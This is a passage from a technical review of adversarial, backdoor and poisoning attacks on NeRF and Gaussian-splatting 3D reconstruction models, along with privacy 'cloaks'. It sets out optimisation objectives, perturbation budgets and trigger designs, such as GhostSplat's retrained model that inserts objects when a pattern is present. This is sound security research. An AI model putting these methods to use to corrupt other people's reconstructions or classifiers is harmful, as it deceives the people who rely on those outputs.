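$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ i\in A}\ \sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\|\hat C(r,f_\Delta)-C^*(r)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal R$ contains the rays of the whole picture, including the parts that nobody edited. This matters because one source pixel influences the rendering in many places: the encoder mixes information over a wide area, and many rays look up the same features. If the sum covered only the edited region, ruining the rest of the picture would cost the attacker nothing, and NeRFool showed how easily a small perturbation does that. Outside the edit, $C^*$ is simply the clean rendering, so the rays there penalise any departure from it. Horváth and Józsa call this an important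 regulariser, although they report no run without it.

IBRNet's design also restricts which objects an attacker can insert. The network blends colours from the source photographs instead of predicting new ones (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The points along a ray project onto a line in each source view, so the rendered pixel is a mixture of colours from those lines, or darker if the points are not opaque enough to stop the ray. A faint perturbation barely changes these colours, so the attack has to build the new object from colours already in the photographs. A red ball, for example, can appear in front of a grey wall only if there is some red along the lines. Removing an object looks easier, because some source views probably show the background behind it. Horváth and Józsa do not report results for each kind of edit separately, so their averages cannot confirm this.

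### How many of the views the attacker needs

Horváth and Józsa gave the model 4, 5, 6, 8 or 10 source views and varied the number the attacker could alter from one to all. They used ten scenes and repeated each attack ten times, with 1,000 iterations and ε = 0.01. They don't say whether ε limits the total change or the change at each step. If it limits the total and pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 2.5 levels on a 0–255 scale, less than a third of NeRFool's usual budget. If it limits each step, the total could be much larger.

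They count an attack as successful if the average distance between the pixels of the attacked rendering and those of the edited picture is below 0.015, and as failed if it is above 0.020. The patches in the lower half of the table are 20 by 20 pixels.

| Attack | Altered views | Mean pixel distance | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | 2 of 10 | 0.022 | 19.75 | 0.537 | 0.242 |
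| Small perturbation | 4 of 10 | 0.016 | 21.83 | 0.841 | 0.168 |
| Small perturbation | 10 of 10 | 0.011 | 24.72 | 0.910 | 0.163 |
| Patch | 2 of 10 | 0.022 | 18.43 | 0.588 | 0.256 |
| Patch | 4 of 10 | 0.017 | 21.60 | 0.792 | 0.173 |
| Patch | 10 of 10 | 0.011 | 24.33 | 0.903 | 0.114 |

The attack fails with two altered views, falls between the two thresholds with four, and succeeds with ten. Horváth and Józsa conclude that an attacker needs to alter most of the source views.

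The table has no row for the unattacked rendering, which makes the distances hard to judge. Before the attack, the rendering differs from the edited picture only in the edited area. Suppose the edit fills 2% of the picture and each pixel there is off by 0.3. The mean distance is then 0.006 and the PSNR 27.4 dB, both better than the best attack in the table, so an attacker who did nothing would pass the test for success. The edit would have to fill about 7% of the picture for the unattacked distance to be 0.022.

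The SSIM of 0.537 with two altered views is even stranger. The unattacked rendering would score 1 in every window away from the edit, so an average this low means nearly half of the picture or more does not match the target. Either the edits were much larger than the "small region" that Horváth and Josza's rule of thumb assumes, or the attack damaged areas that the loss was meant to keep unchanged. Their example pictures, made with all ten views altered, are better evidence that the attack can work than the distances are. The evidence for a threshold at a particular number of views is weak.

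Still, the general direction is what IBRNet's design would lead one to expect. A false surface in mid-air needs matching features from all the source views, and Wang and colleagues' network measures the match by the variance of the features, with low variance suggesting a surface. Take a single feature at a point in mid-air, with variance $s^2$ among the clean views. An attacker who controls $k$ of $N$ views can at best set their features to the average of the others, which leaves a variance of

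$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big)s^2$$

Perturbing two of ten views leaves 80% of the disagreement with the false surface, because the eight unaltered views still conflict with it. Perturbing four leaves 60%, and perturbing all ten leaves none.

When an attacker tries to hide a real surface, all views agree at the start, and moving $k$ of the $N$ views by an amount $a$ creates a variance of $\frac{k}{N}(1-\frac{k}{N})a^2$. Two views out of ten produce 0.16$a^2$, and the maximum for any number of views is 0.25$a^2$. This suggests that an attacker should need fewer views to remove an object than to insert one. The real network is more complicated because it uses many features, compares neighbouring points on the ray, and learns weights that can discount a view that disagrees with the rest (Wang and colleagues added these weights to cope with objects that block the view). Splitting the averages by kind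 of edit would be an easy way to test the prediction.

Fu and colleagues reported that extra source views make a model more vulnerable, but their attacker altered every view. An attacker who can alter only a fixed number of photographs loses influence as people the attacker does not control add more. For example, two altered views are half of a set of four but only a fifth of a set of ten.

An attacker may be able to control most of the source views for a rendering without controlling most of the photographs in the collection. To render a picture, IBRNet looks for photographs taken near the target view and uses only the few whose viewing directions are most similar. If a randomly chosen tenth of a large collection is altered, at least four of the ten source views will be altered for only about 1.3% of target views. But an attacker who takes ten photographs from around one spot may supply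 all ten source views for a rendering from there, even if the collection contains a thousand others. Horváth and Józsa did not test this because they fixed the source views in advance, but it makes a shared collection much less safe than their conclusion suggests.

### Patches in the middle of the picture

The second attack puts an adversarial patch into each altered view. Horváth and Józsa placed it at the centre of the image, away from the edited region, so that a successful attack had to change the rendering at a distance. They tried squares of 2, 5, 10 and 20 pixels a side. Attacks typically began to work at 10 by 10, provided that enough views contained a patch. They say that four patched views out of ten were generally sufficient. However, four views with the largest patch gave 0.017, which missed the 0.015 they require, and four of ten is not the majority they say the attacker needs.

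With all ten views, the patch does about as well as the small perturbation, and better on LPIPS. This is surprising because the patch is so small. A 20×20-pixel square covers 0.13% of a 640×480 photograph and lets the attacker change 1,200 values per view, compared with 921,600 for a perturbation of the whole photograph.

Horváth and Józsa do not explain why the effect reaches so far. A likely reason is the design of the encoder, which Wang and colleagues describe in their supplement. It shrinks a 640 by 480 photograph to a grid of 40 by 30 cells before enlarging it again, so each cell draws on a wide area. It also uses instance normalisation, which subtracts a channel's mean over the whole image and divides by its standard deviation. If a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the 1,200 cells, and the patch drives four of them to 30, the standard deviation rises to 2 and normalisation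 halves the values in all the other cells, including those in the far corners. That alone would only make the features fainter, but the attacker can push different channels by different amounts, and so change the features everywhere in the view. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation on IBRNet itself.

### One sticker in every photograph

Horváth and Józsa write in their abstract that patches "could be robust enough to be used in real world applications", but their experiments give little support for this. They optimised each view's patch separately, so the same square could be mostly red in one photograph and mostly green in the next, whereas a sticker on a wall would have the same colours in every photograph. Over ten views they optimised 12,000 values, ten times as many as a single sticker of the same resolution has.

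The patch's position is also unrealistic. A real sticker would stay at the centre of every photograph only if every photographer aimed at it, and even then they would see it from different angles and distances. The sticker would also be part of the scene, so a faithful model would render it, but the edited picture contains no patch. A physical attack would therefore have to keep the sticker out of the rendered scene while inserting the false object, or the attacker would have to accept a visible sticker.

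Horváth and Józsa acknowledge the separate optimisation and the fixed position, and call the results preliminary. Yet they conclude that the position and viewing angle of the patches had little impact. They kept every patch at the centre, so they have no evidence for that.

For a physical sticker, the attacker would have to optimise a single texture $p$ through all the views at once:

$$\min_p\ \mathbb E_g\Big[L\big(f(\{I_i\oplus W_i(g(p))\}_i)\big)\Big]$$

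Here $W_i$ distorts the sticker to match how camera $i$ would see it, $\oplus$ pastes it into the photograph, and $g$ stands for random changes in lighting and print colour.

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method with a different purpose. The researchers put a patterned disc under an object. The disc is made of identical wedges, so it looks much the same from many sides. Models that estimate camera positions from the photographs then place the cameras in nearly the same direction, and the reconstruction fails. To design the wedge, the researchers rendered the disc in scenes with random objects and surroundings, from two random viewpoints at a time, and regularly restricted its colours to those a printer can produce. They report that the disc works both physically and in simulation.

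That attack prevents a reconstruction rather than adding a chosen object to one. It also targets the step that estimates camera positions, but IBRNet is given those positions. *PatchPoison* (2026) argues that such discs are conspicuous and must be in place before anyone takes a photograph, so it returns to adding a small patch digitally to finished photographs. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published sticker or other physical object that makes a generalizable NeRF show or hide a chosen thing.

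### The same object from another viewpoint

Horváth and Józsa optimised and scored each attack at only one target view, and did not examine the depth that the model predicts. The inserted object may therefore be a flat illusion that breaks up as soon as the camera moves. This is likely, because Fu and colleagues found that perturbations made for one target view did almost no harm to other views on the same model. A viewer who moves around the scene might notice the object flickering in and out, but the attack could still serve someone who publishes a single rendered picture as evidence.

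Later work has produced false objects that stay in place, but it assumes a much more powerful attacker. *GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attacks feed-forward Gaussian splatting models, which turn a few photographs into ellipsoids in one pass. The attacker retrains a public model and redistributes it. The altered model works normally unless the input photographs contain a faint fixed pattern, which changes pixel values by at most about 8 levels. When the pattern is present, the model adds an object to any scene.

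The training target keeps the object in place. Gao and colleagues chose one 3D point, 35% of the way through the depth range in front of the first camera, and painted the object where this point projects in each target view. When they instead painted it at the same image position in every view, the model learned nothing. On 200 scenes not used for the retraining, the object appeared in 97.3% of 998 new views between the given ones.

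These objects are cruder than those in a hand-edited picture. Most are patches of colour, and the lettering on an inserted sign came out blurry. "Deletion" means producing a dark hole, scored as one minus the mean brightness of a window around the chosen point. In Horváth and Józsa's edited picture, background replaced the object. The attacker also doesn't pick an object in the victim's scene, because the position depends only on the first camera.

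Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only one of the two photographs their models take. The object appeared in 97.3% of the new views when both photographs contained the pattern, as reported above, in 56.2% when only the first did, and in 5.2% when only the second did. They expected this difference because the first camera fixes the object's position. They added the pattern to the image files in every test, and they list physical capture among the open questions.

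## Misleading a classifier that sees the rendered views

NeRFool and Horváth and Józsa's attack both change a rendering in ways that a person can see. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *NeRFail*, wanted renderings that still look right to a person but that an image classifier mislabels, and from most viewpoints instead of one. (Jiang and Zhang also led the work on IPA-NeRF, the attack on the stop sign.) Their victim is a per-scene NeRF, so the perturbation has to go in through the photographs and come out again in the renderings. With $\phi$ for the classifier's chosen label and $y$ for the correct one, they look for a NeRF $F_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that solves

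$$\max\ P_v\big[\phi(I_v(F_{\mathrm{adv}}))\neq y\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat C(r,F_{\mathrm{adv}})-C(r)\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

where $I_v$ is the rendering from viewpoint $v$. Jiang and colleagues avoid the bi-level optimisation that this would normally require by treating the perturbation as paint. They work out a faint pattern on the object's surface, add it to the photographs as each camera would see it, and rely on ordinary training to reproduce it.

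### From pixels to surface points and back

The attacker first trains a NeRF on the clean photographs and picks three of them. For every pixel in those three, the attacker finds the one sample on the ray that contributes most:

$$M(r)=o+t_{i^*}d,\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i\,T_i\alpha_i$$

In the earlier example of haze, a red surface and a blue wall, the weights were 0.095, 0.782 and 0.122, so the pixel belongs to the red surface, which has the largest weight. (The published formula also multiplies each weight by the sample's colour, but colour has three channels, so the product has no single maximum. The method presumably uses the weight alone.) Three photographs of 800 by 800 pixels give 1.92 million points, and each point $x_j$ stores a colour change $z_j$.

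A pixel in any other photograph has its own surface point $x$, which rarely coincides with a stored one. Its colour change is a weighted average over the nearest stored points $N(x)$:

$$\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in N(x)}w_j z_j}{\sum_{j\in N(x)}w_j},\qquad w_j=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x_j-x\|^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

Here $s$ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. Suppose three neighbours lie at distances of 0.5$s$, $s$ and 2$s$ and store changes of +32, +32 and −32 levels. The pixel then changes by about +27, because the farthest neighbour has little weight. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if the attacker keeps every stored change within ε, the change to every photograph also stays within ε.

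NeRFail-S, the simple version, is PGD on the stored changes. The attacker goes through the views one at a time, for up to 100 rounds, and for each view applies

$$z\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(z+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L(f(I_v+\delta_v(z)),y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

where $I_v$ is now the clean photograph, $L$ the classification loss and η = 2 levels. All views write to the same points, so a step that helps in one view can undo part of a step from another. The update also goes ahead in views where the classifier is already wrong.

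NeRFail skips those views. For each remaining one, the attacker estimates the smallest change that would tip the classifier over, with a method borrowed from an older attack called DeepFool. Let $g_k$ be the score of a wrong label $k$ minus the score of the correct label, which is negative while the classifier is right. If $g_k$ were exactly linear, the shortest step to the point where the two labels tie would be

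$$\Delta z=\frac{|g_k|}{\|\nabla g_k\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_k$$

with length $|g_k|/\|\nabla g_k\|_2$. The attacker picks the wrong label with the shortest step and adds that step to $z$.

In practice the step is much longer than the minimum, because Jiang and colleagues add two constants to the gap in the numerator, a safety margin of 8 and an "acceleration" of 100. If the correct label leads by 10, the numerator becomes 118, and the step is about twelve times the length needed. The safety margin raised the success rate after retraining from 74% to 92% on viewpoints the attacker had not used.

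Both attacks need the classifier's gradients, the camera positions and a clean NeRF of the scene, but nothing from the NeRF that the victim will train later.

### What survives retraining

The test data are the eight synthetic objects from the original NeRF paper, each with 100 training, 200 test and 100 validation photographs. Jiang and colleagues report four success rates, whose labels are easy to misread because the T in them stands for testing and not for training:

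- DA-T: test photographs that the attacker perturbed directly.
- DA-V: validation photographs that the attacker did not use.
- RN-T: renderings from the test viewpoints by a new NeRF, trained on perturbed training photographs.
- RN-V: renderings by such a NeRF from the validation viewpoints.

They compare their attacks with two that don't account for 3D geometry. IGSM computes a separate perturbation for each photograph by repeatedly stepping along the sign of the gradient. UAP, a universal adversarial perturbation, adds the same 2D pattern to every photograph. ViT-B/16 is a transformer classifier, and Inception v3 is an older convolutional one.

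| Classifier | Attack | DA-T | DA-V | RN-T | RN-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | IGSM | 99.9% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | UAP | 100.0% | 97.3% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | NeRFail-S | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | NeRFail | 98.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| Inception v3 | IGSM | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Inception v3 | UAP | 46.8% | 28.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Inception v3 | NeRFail-S | 72.6% | 71.5% | 66.5% | 61.4% |
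| Inception v3 | NeRFail | 66.0% | 38.0% | 50.2% | 42.4% |

The two 2D attacks fool ViT-B/16 on nearly all the photographs but have no effect on the views rendered after retraining. The classifier mislabels between 1.4% and 2.9% of those views, which is close to the 2.3% it mislabelled among the unaltered test photographs. NeRFail-S remains almost as effective after retraining because its surface pattern is the same in all the photographs, and training averages away only the differences between them.

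IGSM's zero on unused photographs means little, since a perturbation made for one photograph has no counterpart in another. The comparison with UAP is more informative, but UAP also changes the empty background, where the NeRF has no surface to attach a pattern to, while NeRFail changes only the object. Jiang and colleagues do not report results for a UAP confined to the object, which would have separated the effect of agreement between views from the effect of where the perturbation is placed.

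The result held up when Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AegisRF*, ran both attacks at ε = 32 against ViT-B/16 on the same eight objects. The classifier's accuracy on renderings fell from 99.00% to 2.00% with NeRFail-S and to 7.75% with NeRFail. NeRFail was more effective in this test than in the original paper. Both groups attacked the original NeRF design, and Jiang and colleagues also used it for the attacker's own model. They did not test a collection in which only some of the training photographs are altered.

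### Budget, object and classifier

Jiang and colleagues varied the budget on Inception v3, apparently with only one object, the toy Lego bulldozer they used in most of their tests.

| Attack | Images | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSM | DA-T | 84.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| IGSM | RN-T | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| UAP | DA-T | 0.0% | 14.5% | 93.0% |
| UAP | RN-T | 0.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
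| NeRFail-S | DA-T | 1.5% | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| NeRFail-S | RN-T | 2.0% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| NeRFail | DA-T | 6.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NeRFail | RN-T | 5.0% | 63.0% | 96.5% |

Both versions of NeRFail barely work at ε = 8, the budget at which NeRFool severely degrades a rendering. IGSM fools the classifier on 84.5% of the photographs with the same budget, so the classifier itself is not the obstacle. NeRFail seems to need a larger budget because it uses one pattern for 200 views, each of which would be best attacked with a different pattern.

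NeRFail-S outperforms NeRFail only at the largest budget, although Jiang and colleagues write that it does so consistently. At ε = 16, NeRFail is ahead both on the attacked photographs and after retraining, perhaps because it uses its steps on the views that still need them.

Success also depends heavily on the object. For NeRFail on Inception v3 at ε = 32, the success rate on unused viewpoints after retraining was 99% for a microphone, 56% for a set of balls in different materials, 47% for a hot dog and 16% for a ship. It was 92% for the Lego bulldozer, if that was the object in the budget test. These five average 62%, but the average in the main table is 42.4%. The decimals in that table are possible only if all eight objects were pooled, so the three that Jiang and colleagues do not list separately (a chair, a drum kit and a ficus) must have averaged about 10%, assuming the same settings.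 The individual results they chose to show therefore make the attack look more successful than it was across all eight objects.

Changing the classifier affects the success rate as much. For the bulldozer, again rendered from unused viewpoints after retraining, NeRFail succeeded on 100% of renderings against ResNet-50, 86% against EfficientNet-B0, 80% against AlexNet, 46% against VGG-16 and 23% against MobileNet-v2. These were white-box attacks, since Jiang and colleagues computed the perturbation with each classifier's own gradients. When the attack aimed for a specific wrong label, it succeeded on 76% of such renderings for drums, 51% for hot dog and only 2% for "materials".

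All these classifiers choose among eight labels, and each label was learned from 100 pictures of a single object. This is a much narrower task than recognising bulldozers in general, and a network trained for it may rely on crude cues such as overall colour. The results are good evidence that a surface pattern survives training, but weaker evidence of how often it would fool a classifier in ordinary use.

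### Whether 32 levels can go unnoticed

Jiang and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible, though they concede that those of NeRFail-S are more noticeable. They report that NeRFail-S, at ε = 32, changed about 554,000 values with an L2 norm of 12,566. That is a root-mean-square change of roughly 17 levels per altered value, compared with 14 for NeRFail. If the photographs were 800 by 800 pixels, less than a third of the values in each were altered. The PSNR for NeRFail-S would then be about 29 dB over the whole picture but under 24 dB over the object alone.

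No study seems to have tested whether people notice NeRFail's patterns, and studies of other perturbations disagree about how visible they are. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with the originals side by side. Budgets of 16 and 32 scored above 2.5 on a scale where 2 means perceptible but not annoying and 3 means perceptible and annoying. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out more than 80% of the altered images at a budget of 8. But in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), nearly all of the ten volunteers rated images at a budget of 16 as normal.

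The pattern matters as well as the budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people had to choose the 20 most altered of 40 images, all with a budget of 16. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another. (The rates have to average 50%, since the participants had to pick half of the images, so they rank the attacks and do not measure how many images a person would notice.)

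The evidence that perturbations are invisible at a budget of 32 is weak. *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports a mean SSIM against the clean images of 0.85 at a budget of 8 and 0.47 at 32, and declines to call the perturbations imperceptible. Kim and colleagues' renderings also became visibly less accurate under NeRFail-S, as PSNR fell from 28.28 dB to 22.42 dB, which doubles the typical pixel error. Someone who has never seen the clean object might mistake the pattern for a rough texture, but the evidence supports little more than calling it "easily overlooked".

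### One surface per ray

NeRFail assumes that objects are opaque, so that a single point accounts for each pixel. If a curtain behind tinted glass contributes 55% of a pixel's colour and the glass 45%, the mapping assigns the whole perturbation to the curtain. From a slanted viewpoint, the ray travels further through the glass, which may then contribute more than the curtain. If it does, the curtain gets no perturbation in that photograph, so the perturbation is inconsistent across photographs and the attack loses the property that lets it survive training. Smoke, hair, wire fences and water should cause similar trouble, as should mirrors, since a NeRF often represents a reflection as a scene behind the mirror.

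The ship, which sits in water, might be an example. NeRFail fooled Inception v3 on 98.5% of the attacked photographs of it but on 17% of the unused ones. However, the bulldozer, a solid object, shows a similar drop with MobileNet-v2, from 97% to 12%. A test on a few transparent objects would show how much the assumption matters.

### Changing the model instead of the photographs

Nguyen, Ergezer and Green (2024), in *AdvIRL*, edit the trained model rather than the photographs. They target Instant-NGP, a fast kind of NeRF that keeps most of its parameters in tables of features. They first cut the object out of its background and fit the model to the result. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, then takes renderings of the object as input and proposes changes to the model's roughly 13 million parameters. Instant-NGP renders the altered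 object from several angles, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, scores each picture. The reward is based on those scores and, in the simplest version, is the probability that the picture does not show the true class.

Nguyen and colleagues call the attack black-box because the agent needs no gradients from the classifier. The term applies only to the classifier. The attacker must be able to overwrite the NeRF's parameters, render from it repeatedly, and read the classifier's confidence each time. The reward would be much less informative if the attacker could see only the final label.

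The agent made CLIP label a banana as a slug and a truck as a cannon with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that CLIP assigned the chosen class to most of the rendered images across their three scenes, over a range of angles and distances. In the third scene, a lighthouse, the changes spread beyond the object. The simple reward depends only on the classifier and doesn't penalise changes to the object's appearance, so a banana altered to really look like a slug would also score well, which NeRFail's limit on pixel changes prevents.

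Searching 13 million parameters with a single number as feedback is slow, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest restricting the search to the most important ones. An attacker who has the classifier's weights would do better using gradients. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PGD to the colours in a Gaussian splatting scene. After 11 steps, an object detector labelled a car as a person.

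Editing the trained model avoids NeRFail's main difficulty, because every view is rendered from the same densities and colours. A change is therefore consistent across views and does not have to survive training. The attacker can also alter density, whereas NeRFail only changes surface colours. However, refitting the scene from clean photographs removes the edit, while perturbed photographs corrupt every NeRF trained on them. Refitting is not always possible. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often download finished Gaussian splatting scenes without the source photographs.

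Kim and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much access to the model is worth. AegisRF is meant as protection: the owner of a NeRF adds small changes to its colours and densities so that other people's recognition software fails on it. A second network learns where changes in density would show and limits them there. These are the results on ViT-B/16, with the two NeRFail attacks for comparison:

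| Method | What changes | Accuracy | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 99.00% | 28.28 | 0.098 |
| NeRFail-S | photographs | 2.00% | 22.42 | 0.151 |
| NeRFail | photographs | 7.75% | 23.74 | 0.132 |
| Plain fine-tuning | model | 2.13% | 23.67 | 0.199 |
| AegisRF | model | 1.88% | 26.33 | 0.127 |

AegisRF lowers the classifier's accuracy as much as NeRFail-S does and keeps almost 4 dB more image quality. Plain fine-tuning of the NeRF's weights towards wrong labels, which requires the same access as AegisRF, gains only 1.25 dB over NeRFail-S and scores worse on LPIPS. Most of AegisRF's advantage therefore comes from choosing carefully where to make the changes.

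Direct control of density matters more when the software reads the 3D model itself. Kim and colleagues also attacked a program that finds objects in a grid of colours and densities taken from a NeRF. Without an attack, it found 66.6% of the objects, counting only those it marked with a fairly accurate box. Changing only colours lowered this to 59.8% and changing only densities to 59.0%, but changing both lowered it to 4.8%, with the rendered images almost as close to the real ones as before. Colour changes alone lowered it to as little as 10.4% when Kim and colleagues relaxed the penalty for degrading the images, which reduced image quality by about 0.7 dB.

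## Altering photographs to prevent reconstruction

AegisRF protects someone who owns a finished NeRF. A person who has only photographs can perturb them before publishing to try to stop strangers from turning them into a 3D model. *Shielding the Unseen* (Wu, Feng and Huang, 2023) addresses the concern that someone could use pictures on social media to reconstruct a user's surroundings without consent. In its method, the owner of the images carries out a poisoning attack.

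### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Wu and colleagues bend each photograph slightly. Every pixel of the new photograph takes its colour from a nearby place $(u_i,v_i)$ in the original, and a flow vector gives the offset to that place. The place usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the four nearest ones, $N$:

$$x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}=\sum_{q\in N}x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)(1-|v_i-v_q|)$$

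If the place lies 30% of the way from a pixel at level 100 to its right-hand neighbour at level 200, the blended level is 130. The blend is differentiable, so PGD can adjust the flow vectors. The budget ρ limits each component of every vector. Wu and colleagues do not state its unit, but the definition implies pixels. At their usual ρ = 10, a pixel may take its colour from up to ten pixels away horizontally and ten vertically.

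The bi-level problem has the usual form for poisoning, where $\delta$ now stands for all the flow vectors. The inner problem is to fit a NeRF to the bent photographs, and the outer problem is to find the $\delta$ that makes its renderings differ most from the original ones. To approximate the solution, Wu and colleagues train one model for ten steps on the bent photographs, update $\delta$ with a single PGD step, and repeat this 2,500 times. They use TensoRF, a fast NeRF variant that stores most of the scene in compact grids of numbers. One scene takes about six hours on one graphics card.

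As with any poisoning of a per-scene NeRF, the gradient for the PGD step has to go back through at least some of the training. For one training step with learning rate $\alpha$, from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta'}\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}$$

where $L$ is the rendering error and $\ell$ the training loss. Wu and colleagues note that the training steps link the weights to $\delta$, but not how many of the ten steps the gradient covers. In any case it leaves out the effect of $\delta$ on all earlier rounds.

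### Why a shift disturbs the geometry

A NeRF learns the distance of a surface from how far its image shifts between photographs. Suppose two cameras are side by side, 10 cm apart, each with a focal length of 800 pixels. A point 2 m away appears 800 × 0.1 / 2 = 40 pixels further to the side in one photograph than in the other. If the owner of the photographs shifts the point by 10 pixels in one of them, the difference becomes 30 or 50 pixels, which corresponds to 2.67 m or 1.60 m. A colour change of 8 levels doesn't move the edges of objects, so the photographs remain consistent with the original distance.

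The shifts also have to be inconsistent with one another. If they matched photographs of a warped room, the NeRF would learn a sharp model of the warped room. If a whole photograph moved sideways by the same amount, software that estimates camera positions could compensate for most of the shift by turning the camera slightly. When the shifts vary within each photograph and between photographs, no single distance fits them all, so the NeRF produces a blurred model. This is consistent with the blurring Wu and colleagues saw in the views, especially towards the edges.

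They did not measure whether bending works better than recolouring. Their evidence is a figure in which a colour attack tints the new view. They argue that the tint alone could lower the score, even if the reconstruction succeeded. The same objection applies to bending, because a sharp rendering that is a few pixels out of place also scores badly on PSNR.

### Results on 29 scenes

Wu and colleagues perturbed photographs of the eight LLFF scenes and 21 other real scenes at ρ = 10. They then trained the original NeRF and fine-tuned IBRNet on the warped LLFF photographs. Neither model had been used to make the perturbations.

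| Model | Scenes | PSNR (dB), clean → bent | SSIM, clean → bent | LPIPS, clean → bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensoRF | 8 LLFF | 26.73 → 19.99 | 0.839 → 0.539 | 0.204 → 0.526 |
| TensoRF | 21 others | 22.20 → 18.65 | 0.712 → 0.417 | 0.281 → 0.568 |
| Original NeRF | 8 LLFF | 26.50 → 16.39 | 0.811 → 0.389 | 0.250 → 0.661 |
| IBRNet, fine-tuned | 8 LLFF | 26.73 → 20.48 | 0.851 → 0.577 | 0.175 → 0.444 |

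The damage varies a lot between scenes, even among the interiors that a privacy tool should cover. TensoRF lost 10.7 dB on "room" but only 1.6 dB on "livingroom". Someone viewing the "livingroom" reconstruction would probably still see most of what the owner wanted to hide.

Surprisingly, the perturbation degraded the original NeRF more than the model it was made for. The clean scores may partly explain this. Those for IBRNet come from the IBRNet paper, and the averages for the original NeRF match those Mildenhall and colleagues published in 2020. If Wu and colleagues did not retrain the original NeRF on clean photographs, some of the 10 dB could come from differences in setup. The perturbation clearly transfers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

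They also re-estimated the camera positions from the warped photographs, as a real user would have to. This makes the test more realistic, but it doesn't separate the damage caused by errors in those positions from the damage caused by fitting the scene to warped photographs.

Wu and colleagues call the deformation imperceptible, but they report no test with observers and no measurement of the altered photographs. Their objective, as printed, has no term that makes neighbouring pixels move together, so a limit of ten pixels permits quite rough distortion. The deformation should be much harder to see at ρ = 1. At that setting, it lowered PSNR from 28.60 dB to 24.54 dB on "flower", about half the loss at ρ = 10, and from 19.87 dB to 18.92 dB on "orchids", about a third of the loss at ρ = 10.

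### A checkerboard in the corner

*PatchPoison* directly targets the estimation of camera positions and needs no optimisation. The owner adds the same small checkerboard to the same corner of every photograph. COLMAP estimates camera positions by matching distinctive points between photographs, and a checkerboard contains many such points. Because these points stay at identical pixel positions although the camera has moved, they contradict the matches from the real scene and distort the estimated positions.

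On synthetic objects, a patch of 12 by 12 pixels in an 800 by 800 photograph lowered the PSNR of Gaussian splatting from 32.96 dB to 18.06 dB. Most renderings in the qualitative tests were completely black. Real scenes were harder to corrupt because the patch blends into rich textures. A patch 2% as wide as the photograph left PSNR at 30.57 dB. Lowering it to 21.50 dB required a patch 12.5% as wide, which is easy to see.

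Anyone who notices the patch can crop it off. The *PatchPoison* experiments applied JPEG compression and blur to clean photographs, for comparison with the patch, so they do not show whether the patch survives either. Wadekar and colleagues, who designed the patch, also expect learned methods such as DUSt3R and MASt3R to resist it better, because these methods do not match individual keypoints.

*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) describes an attack on VGGT, which reconstructs a scene from several photographs in one pass. Universal perturbations failed against VGGT, as UAP did after retraining in the NeRFail tests. The attack instead trains a generator that accounts for which parts of the photographs correspond. An owner could use such perturbations for protection, although the paper presents them as an attack.

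### A failed reconstruction that carries a mark

Some models need only one photograph. Song, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Cloak*, targeted Triplane Gaussian Splatting (TGS), which first predicts a cloud of 3D points from the picture and then turns the points into ellipsoids. They wanted the cloud to form a chosen letter or number when seen from one direction, so that the owner could recognise a model made from the stolen picture. With $\mathcal E$ for the part of TGS that predicts the points, $\mathrm{Proj}_v$ for the projection along direction $v$ and $P_w$ for the points of the letter, they solve

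$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{CD}\big(\mathrm{Proj}_v(\mathcal E(I+\delta)),\,P_w\big)$$

by 100 steps of PGD. CD is the Chamfer distance, which matches each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other and combines the distances.

At ε = 2, a quarter of NeRFool's usual budget, reconstructions from cloaked photographs had a PSNR of 12.47 dB against those from clean photographs, measured on 950 pictures of everyday objects. The PSNR was 19.32 dB for an attack on the image features and 23.35 dB for random noise, so the points are much more vulnerable than the features. Raising the budget to 8 changed the cloak's result by 0.03 dB. The cloak also disrupted LGM, another Gaussian model, on three example scenes, though Song and colleagues computed it separately for LGM. They show pictures with readable letters but do not report how often the letter is readable, which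 an owner would need to know for a copyright claim.

Ordinary image operations were also tried on the cloaked photographs. In this table, the Chamfer distance measures how far the reconstructed shape is from the one made from uncloaked photographs, so a low value means the protection has failed.

| Operation | PSNR (dB) | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.05 | 155.6 |
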